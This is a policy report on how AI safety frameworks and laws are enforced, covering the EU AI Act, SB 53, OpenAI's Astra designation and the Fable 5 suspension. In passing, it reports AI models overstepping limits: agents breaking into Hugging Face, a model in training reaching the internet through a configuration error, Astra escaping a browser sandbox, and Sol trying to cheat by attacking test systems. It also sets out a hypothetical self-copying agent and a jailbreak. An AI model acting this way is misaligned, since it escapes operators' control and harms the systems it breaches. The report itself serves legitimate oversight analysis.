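Outside reviewers have given the companies poor marks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked eight experts to grade eight developers on 35 indicators for its December 2025 AI Safety Index. The indicators covered both what the developers publish and what they do. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Researchers led by SaferAI, another non-profit, scored twelve published safety frameworks that year against 65 criteria, many of them taken from other hazardous industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%, and a framework combining the best practice of all twelve companies would have reached only 52%. Both assessments predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework. The second assessed only the texts, so a company could score well without following its framework.

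### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical rules in August 2026. On the night of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

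Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework. Read literally, the framework went further and required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards of a Critical standard, but OpenAI let some Astra training continue. It could argue that "cannot rule out" was not yet a finding that Astra was Critical, or that the new controls were the required safeguards. Both arguments are plausible, but OpenAI itself decided whether to accept them.

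The company wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said the update was still to come. Two weeks later it designated Astra as Critical, apparently under the old version.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) gives the evidence for the designation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack. In tests run by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

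The same post argues that Astra was safe enough to release. In tests where people tried to trick it into cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. Monitoring software would stop suspicious activity, and at first, only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber capabilities. The release began on 3 September.

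These results are encouraging, though a refusal rate of 91.5% means that the model failed to refuse about one forbidden request in twelve, and another safeguard had to catch it. A model may also behave better when it detects a trap than it does elsewhere. OpenAI could have weighed both points properly and still decided to release, but *Path to Astra* states the conclusion as something "we believe" and does not name anyone who reached it. Under the framework, the advisory group would have made a recommendation, and Sam Altman or someone he designated would have decided. The post does not mention the board's committee.

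Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the release. The company promised in August to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra, but its framework leaves outside testing to the company's discretion. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) relied on OpenAI's statements in reporting the designation. In November the company agreed to let four outside evaluators work with its internal systems, although Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their access falls short of what Altman had pledged.

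### Pauses and a withdrawn pledge

Capability thresholds played little part in OpenAI's longest stoppages in 2026. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks.

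OpenAI's framework did not clearly require any of this. If a safeguard turns out not to work as expected, the framework calls only for a review. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed to go beyond the framework, and it estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

Some of the new practices also suit a fast-moving model better than a board vote would. When a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A later system, Control Room, can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. The software running a model must get permission from Control Room before producing an answer, according to The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает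 ИИ-модель*. If Control Room fails, the models stop, at least in frontier research, where OpenAI introduced this rule first.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was then still working on a framework to codify this. Until that framework is finished, the company's strictest practices depend on management's current intentions, which can change without a board vote.

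In 2023, Anthropic pledged in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place for a more dangerous model. The February 2026 version removed the pledge, and Anthropic no longer commits to stopping when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may be no safer.

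This argument has some merit, but a pledge to pause matters most when competition is close, because a company then has more to lose by pausing. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that the company will still slow down when it thinks it should, but the old pledge would also have applied when its leaders didn't want to.

### The race problem

Suppose two invented companies, Alder and Birch, each have a model ready for release but could make it safer by waiting six months. If both release now, each earns $10 billion. If both wait, each earns $9 billion, because the income comes later. If only one waits, it loses most of its customers and earns $3 billion, while the other earns $14 billion. Each hasty release also adds a 5% chance of an accident that would cost each company $60 billion, so on average it costs each of them $3 billion. After subtracting the expected accident costs, the companies can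 expect these profits, in billions of dollars:

| | Birch waits | Birch releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Alder waits | Alder 9, Birch 9 | Alder 0, Birch 11 |
| Alder releases now | Alder 11, Birch 0 | Alder 4, Birch 4 |

Alder does better by releasing whether Birch waits (11 instead of 9) or releases (4 instead of 0). The same is true for Birch, so both release and expect 4, although both would have preferred the 9 they could expect if both waited. A promise by Alder to wait doesn't help unless something holds Birch to the same promise.

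A penalty of more than $4 billion for releasing early would change the outcome, because each company would then do better by waiting, no matter what the other did. An enforceable agreement between them could do the same.

In the example, the companies bear a large part of the cost of an accident. Suppose instead that most of the harm falls on other people and each company loses only $6 billion. Each company can then expect $9.4 billion if both release without waiting, compared with $9 billion if both wait. Alder and Birch would have no reason to sign an agreement to delay, and only someone acting for the public would want one.

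Real developers have more room to be cautious than Alder and Birch. They face the same choice repeatedly, they can watch one another, and some customers prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in 2026 without a binding agreement. But the delays they reported lasted between 11 days and several weeks, which a company can recover from fairly easily. A year's delay would be harder to recover from, particularly for Anthropic because of its long cloud contracts.

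### Can anyone enforce a framework?

California's law is the most direct way to enforce these commitments. A large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can seek. That is tiny beside the $4 billion that Alder and Birch would need, but a company officially found to have broken its safety rules could also lose customers and staff, which could hurt it more than the penalty. The developer may also amend its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

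Fortune reported an early accusation under this law in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework by launching GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High in cybersecurity. The framework's table of requirements calls for safeguards against a model acting on its own before large-scale internal use of any model that is High in cybersecurity. A neighbouring column, which explains the risk, mentions models that can also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI maintained that the safeguards were needed only for models with both abilities, and that it had no firm evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could work autonomously for long periods. The watchdog's reading seems closer to the text, since the column listing the safeguards contains no such condition, but a company that drafts a rule loosely can later use the ambiguity in its defence.

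Which document the law covers may also matter. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. It described the older *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI could therefore argue that a promise made only in the older document, such as the halt at Critical, is not binding under the California statute. No court appears to have decided this.

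An attorney general can also treat a safety commitment as a statement to the public and sue if it was misleading. California did so in November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured people that it tested its models in secure, closely monitored environments but did not follow its own internal policies. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

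The state still has to prove its allegations. This kind of claim works best against statements of present fact, such as a description of how staff monitor a test. It is harder to show that a company misled anyone when it wrote that it "expects" to update a document and then did not do so in time.

Investors can sue too. US securities law makes a company liable for materially false statements in the prospectus for a share offering, even if it made them in good faith. Anthropic therefore has to be careful about how it describes its safeguards to prospective shareholders. But investors can recover only money they lost on their shares, so they would recover nothing over a dangerous release that raised the share price. They also could not easily claim that Anthropic misled them by failing to pause, since it had withdrawn its pledge to do so eight months before it filed the prospectus.

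All these routes punish a company for departing from what it wrote, which gives it a reason to promise less. A developer that promises to halt at a stated threshold takes on more legal risk than one that promises to consider appropriate measures. Stronger enforcement could therefore make the frameworks vaguer, unless the law also sets a minimum for what they must contain.

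## What can regulators see and order under the laws in force?

The European Union comes closest to setting a legal minimum for what developers must do about dangerous models, while California relies mainly on disclosure. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks from them, whatever they have promised in their own frameworks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't.

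### Which models the AI Act covers

The Act's basic duties apply to general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* identifies these mainly by the computation used to train them, which must exceed 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The model must also be able to generate language, images or video. Its developer must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

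Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced models, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it is not that capable. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as under review, so it may change.

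The developer of such a model must test it, including by having people try to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission counts loss of control among the risks that developers must address.

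*Article 55* of the Act states these duties briefly, and the Code of Practice supplies the detail. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it has to convince the Commission that its own approach is adequate. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. In 2025, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

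Under that chapter, a developer gives its safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer also submits a report on each model by the time of release. The developer still writes the framework, but the AI Office can object that the framework is too weak.

The Act requires incident reports "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. Serious cybersecurity breaches include a model copying its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of the company. The Commission has issued a template for these reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that filing one is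 not an admission of wrongdoing.

### What the Commission can demand and order

The European Commission can demand documents from a developer, and under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, this access can include the weights, the source code, the servers that run the model and everything the developer's own employees can access. The Commission can also tell the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, so that the company cannot easily prepare a model for their tests.

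Legally, then, the Commission does not have to rely on what developers tell it. It still has to know which model to test, and it needs staff who can test it well.

If the tests raise serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer for safeguards. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act also lets it ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers there binding.

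This power is a little weaker than officials have made it sound. On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters that the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But under the article, the Commission requests these steps and the developer carries them out. If the developer refuses, the European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A rich company could in principle pay the fine and keep selling the model, though it would risk further fines and losing its European customers' trust.

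The July regulation lets the Commission issue a stronger order in urgent cases. Before opening proceedings for a fine, the Commission can use interim measures to keep a model off the European market. It must see a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and have initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The second condition may not be hard to meet, because a developer that released a plainly dangerous model would probably have failed in its duty to reduce the risks. A developer might instead argue that the Commission exceeded its powers, since Article 93 does not mention interim measures.

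A fine takes much longer. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and each formal step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. This is enough time for a careful case, but the developer will have replaced the model several times by then.

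### The first requests for information

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. In an explanation of its new powers, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

The European Commission first used a formal power under the EU AI Act in late August 2026, when it sent developers requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The earlier date seems likelier because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents developers before the AI Office.

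According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included makers of some of the most advanced models. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published proper summaries of their training data nor joined the informal talks. Arab 48 instead links the figure of 30 to safety and security. Mondaq's account is more detailed, so Arab 48's report is not enough to conclude that the Commission is investigating the safety practices of 30 developers.

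Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request about a general-purpose model, or for giving a misleading answer. According to Mätzler, though, the documents were titled "Simple request for information", which might suggest that an answer was optional.

The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October. It is also building secure facilities where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). No fine, recall or formal proceeding against the developer of a general-purpose model appears to have followed by early December. Four months is a short time for a European investigation, so the lack of action is weak evidence about whether the Commission will use its stronger powers. The timing suggests how long the Commission takes to update what it knows about a developer when it has to request the information in writing.

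### California's reporting law

California's law on safety frameworks, SB 53, covers "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heavier duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with affiliated companies, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law in full.

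A large developer has to explain in its published framework how it identifies dangerous capabilities, decides on safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. The law does not say how strict the framework must be. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could therefore loosen a rule and act on the change before anyone outside the company knows.

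Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, a state agency better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. If they find that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they set themselves.

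The definition of a critical safety incident leaves out many cases in which people lose control of a model. In the earlier example, an agent copies itself to a rented server and stays there for three days. If nobody is hurt, the incident is neither a theft of weights nor a loss of control under the statute, because both require death or bodily injury. It also does not count as catastrophic harm, which requires more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The developer would have to report the incident only if the agent had deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test meant to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

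An agent that simply used a password it had found might fall outside that definition. The EU's Code would require a report of the same escape within five days. California's narrower rule spares the office many trivial reports, but it excludes near misses, which can show that a safeguard is weak before anyone gets hurt.

The statute requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but does not let it inspect a developer, test a model or order a company to stop using one. The attorney general can sue for a penalty, but must rely on other laws to obtain an order that changes a company's conduct, as in the November suit against OpenAI. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents that does not identify the developers.

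### Staff who warn the authorities

SB 53 also bars developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard for a civil case, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

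The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a dangerous agent while working on an unrelated product would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not necessarily warnings about dangers that break no law. The list of people to whom a covered employee may safely report does not include the press or the Office of Emergency Services.

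Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous employee reports, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They need not share a report with an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. The board can therefore learn of employees' concerns without relying on the chief executive to pass them on, although a warning sent in January might not reach the directors until the end of March.

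The AI Office has also set up a whistleblower tool. An employee in San Francisco could use it, but European law might not be able to protect her job. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) serves companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies may also notice problems early.

### China and the United Kingdom

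China's rules mostly cover public release. Since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. In practice, officials can delay a launch, and they can order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules. The assessments deal mainly with what a chatbot tells its users, such as politically forbidden or discriminatory statements, and much less with whether engineers can shut down an agent. The 2023 measures exempt companies that develop or use models without offering them to the public in mainland China.

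The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models. The AI Security Institute, a government body with its own technical staff, tests models by agreement with their developers, sometimes before release and sometimes with the safeguards switched off. It may therefore learn more about a model than officials in California, who receive written summaries. But it cannot demand access, so a developer that expected a bad result could decline to take part. It also cannot delay a release or require a company to fix what it finds.

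### Laws passed but not yet in force

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers, defined by thresholds similar to California's, to publish safety frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. An office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, will oversee the developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

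The version of the RAISE Act that legislators first passed in June 2025 also forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have given the state a direct ground for opposing a release. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text much closer to California's.

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of developers' compliance from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. An auditor can check whether a company did what it claimed, which California's officials mostly have to take on trust. But an auditor who checks only compliance would have to pass a company that follows a weak policy. Tam also reports that Connecticut has adopted a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

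California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which would normally take effect on 1 January 2027. AB 1405 originally proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and stay independent of the companies they audit. SB 813 originally proposed that the state recognise private bodies to which developers could voluntarily submit their models. Such rules can make an audit more trustworthy, but a developer that wants to hide problems would be the least likely to volunteer for one.

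Federal attempts to override state laws could still undo some of these arrangements, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### From the first training run to release

Suppose Alder, the invented company from the race example, plans to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations and sell it in Europe and America. It starts training in January, lets its engineers use the model on company code in April, and releases it in July.

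Alder has to notify the Commission in January. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks from when a model passes the threshold or the developer knows that it will, and Alder knows from its own plan. Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model of the required size, so Alder's published framework applies too. But the law does not require Alder to tell the state that training has begun.

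In April the model starts changing Alder's code. California's law explicitly covers such internal use by requiring the company's framework to describe how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively internally. If Alder follows the default schedule, a summary of its assessment reaches the Office of Emergency Services by July, when its engineers may already have been using the model for three months.

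European law is harder to apply to April. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the Commission regards a model's lifecycle as starting with the first large training run, and that the duties to assess risk and protect the model last for the whole lifecycle. But IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

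An internal tool may count as being on the market. The European Commission's FAQ *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for models used only in a company's internal processes, but it does not cover models with systemic risk. If Alder's engineers in Paris use the model in their daily work, the Act probably applies. If only engineers in San Francisco use it, Alder could argue that nobody has put it into service in the EU. The FAQ's list of what counts as placing a model on the market is not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

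In July, Alder publishes a transparency report for California and submits its model report to the AI Office. It can do both on the day of release and needs nobody's approval. If the Commission is worried, it can try to keep the model out of Europe, but Alder could keep selling it elsewhere and using it in California.

None of these laws explicitly lets a regulator halt a training run. The Commission can request "mitigation measures" after an evaluation, a term broad enough that it might cover pausing training or restricting internal use, but the Commission does not appear to have tried to request either. Regulators' strongest orders mostly concern whether customers can buy the model, so they come late for a loss of control that starts inside a company.

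### What the penalties amount to

Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was over $33 billion, or about $121 million a day. At that rate, it takes roughly 12 minutes to bring in $1 million, the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53, and 36 minutes to bring in $3 million, New York's maximum for a repeated violation.

The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of revenue. If Anthropic kept up its nine-month average for the whole year, its turnover would be about $44 billion and the maximum fine about $1.3 billion. California would have to prove about 1,300 violations to reach that amount. The EU cap rises as a company grows, but with a delay, because the Commission uses the previous year's turnover. For a company whose revenue doubles every year, the maximum fine would equal only five or six days of current revenue.

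Even $1.3 billion is well below the $4 billion needed to make Alder wait for Birch. A 3% fine would reach $4 billion only for a company with a turnover of about $133 billion, and executives would also allow for the chance that the Commission never imposes it. A fine could still deter a developer with little to gain from releasing early. But if a company expects a large advantage from getting ahead of its rivals, keeping its model off the European market would probably cost it more than the fine.

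| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | China's 2023 measures | UK AI Security Institute | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | In force | In force | Voluntary agreements | From 1 January 2027 |
| Threshold | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | Public services that could influence opinion | None in law | Similar to California's |
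| What officials receive | Notice of the model, framework, model report, incident reports; access for tests on demand | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | Security assessment and algorithm registration | Whatever access the developer grants | Framework and incident reports |
| Incident deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if a threat to life is imminent | None specific to loss of control | None | 72 hours |
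| Training and internal use | Notice during training; coverage of internal use partly unclear | Framework and summaries cover internal use | Mostly exempt | By agreement | Largely follows California |
| Power to stop a model | Can keep it off the EU market or request its recall | None in the statute | Can hold up or suspend a public service | None | None in the final version |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | Set by other laws | None | $1 million, then $3 million |

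## How does the US government steer AI developers without a statute?

No federal law lets an American agency license a frontier model or block its release on safety grounds. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control powers granted by Congress to take one of the most capable models off the market in less than five hours. Otherwise, the executive branch relied on requests, government contracts, voluntary agreements and public pressure that year.

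| Lever | How it works | What a developer risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Officials ask a company to delay or limit something | Worse relations with the administration |
| Procurement | Agencies choose whose models to buy and on what terms | Lost contracts |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department requires a licence before foreigners can have a technology | Fines, and prison for wilful violations |
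| Voluntary testing agreement | A developer lets government experts test a model, usually before release | Suspicion, but no legal penalty |
| Public pressure | Officials name a company that has not cooperated | Damage to its reputation |

A call from the White House puts more pressure on an AI developer if other officials can cancel its contracts or demand an export licence. Anthropic had particular reason to worry about such pressure because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk in February, in a dispute that later went to court.

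### The Mythos request

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. It instead set up Project Glasswing, which *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) describes as a $100 million coalition to prepare companies' cyber defences. Around the end of April, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to the model.

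Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, a newsletter article that draws on a Wall Street Journal report, gives two apparent reasons for the government's request. Officials feared that Mythos would fall into the wrong hands, and they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. The government was acting partly as a customer protecting its supply, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the request concerned safety.

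Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, since no law required it to comply. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

### The testing order

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May that would have invited developers to share new models with the government up to 90 days before release. The order was voluntary and carried no penalties. According to Lee, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, relayed Silicon Valley's objections by phone a few hours before the ceremony, and Trump called it off. He said the order would get in the way of America's lead over China.

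On 2 June Trump signed what Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, called a narrower version of the order. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the National Security Agency's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and officials can help choose those partners.

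Secrecy is partly justified, because a published hacking test could show adversaries what the agencies look for. But it also lets officials raise or lower the threshold without the public noticing. The test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that resisted shutdown would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its framework for voluntary hacking tests of frontier AI models. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not released the framework, the measures it would use or a starting date. Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sent staff to talks about the framework, but the White House did not confirm that any of them would take part in the tests, according to CADE Project's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier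 models*.

Officials had already tried public pressure on a reluctant company. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House openly urged Meta in June to sign a review agreement, when OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting their models. Such pressure can work on a company that cares about its standing in Washington, but it gives officials no information about the model until the company agrees.

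### Who suspended Fable 5?

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a government letter about two new models, Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. It disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it had no quick way to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users. Willison (2026), a software developer, had a script calling Fable 5 about once a minute, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm.

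The government did not publish the order. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department, and Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) attributes it to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) infers that the legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often sent letters of this kind to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China. Export law can also treat showing a technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which would explain why the order covered people in California.

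Just Security calls the breadth of the order unprecedented. A model that helps people find software flaws fits awkwardly under a power meant for weapons of mass destruction. But Anthropic complied with the order and lobbied for its reversal, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the law allows such an order.

Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. By its account, the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In a demonstration, this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other companies' models could also find. The government may have had further evidence, since The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions an alleged link to China whose role remains unclear. Outsiders cannot judge whether the suspension was a sensible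 precaution without knowing the government's reasons.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the licence requirement on 30 June, after 18 days. He attached conditions, which Anthropic accepted. Some trusted cyber-defence organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5.

Trump's June order, issued ten days before the suspension, stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing. The order also left agencies' existing powers intact, so it did not make the suspension unlawful. But a developer who read it could reasonably have expected not to need a licence.

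The directive restricted some internal deployment as well as sales, because it shut out Anthropic's foreign employees. American engineers could apparently keep using both models, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the company had to stop training. As far as anyone knows, the government's stated target was misuse by outsiders, so the case is weak evidence of how officials would respond to a model that its developer could not control.

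### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. A later Associated Press report names Sam Altman instead of Brockman.

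Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keeps them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
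- An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

Under the Accord, feedback goes no further than the board. Companies do not have to publish their audit results, and there is no penalty for breaking the agreement, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out. A company that signed and then did nothing might still face a claim that it had misled the public, like the one California has brought over OpenAI's statements about its testing.

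The choice of auditor may matter more than the lack of a penalty. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor specifies a common testing method. A company could therefore hire a lenient firm or replace a strict one. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Desai (2026) calls the agreement's weakness a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is a good one, even though her firm sells AI assurance and could profit from stricter rules.

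The board committees will change little at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have them, or at Meta, where Zuckerberg's votes outweigh everyone else's.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Competitors who do this can risk violating antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between rivals. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Alder and Birch, the companies in the earlier example that would both gain from an enforceable agreement to wait, might therefore be sued for making one.

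### What the Accord and the Force have produced

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The Force coordinates policy across government and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. Its members are to consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

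*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. He would know this approach from his time as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. American stockbrokers largely regulate themselves through a private body called FINRA, which can fine or expel them. But federal law makes most brokers join such a body, and the commission approves its rules. Without a similar law, a developer expelled from an AI organisation could carry on training models.

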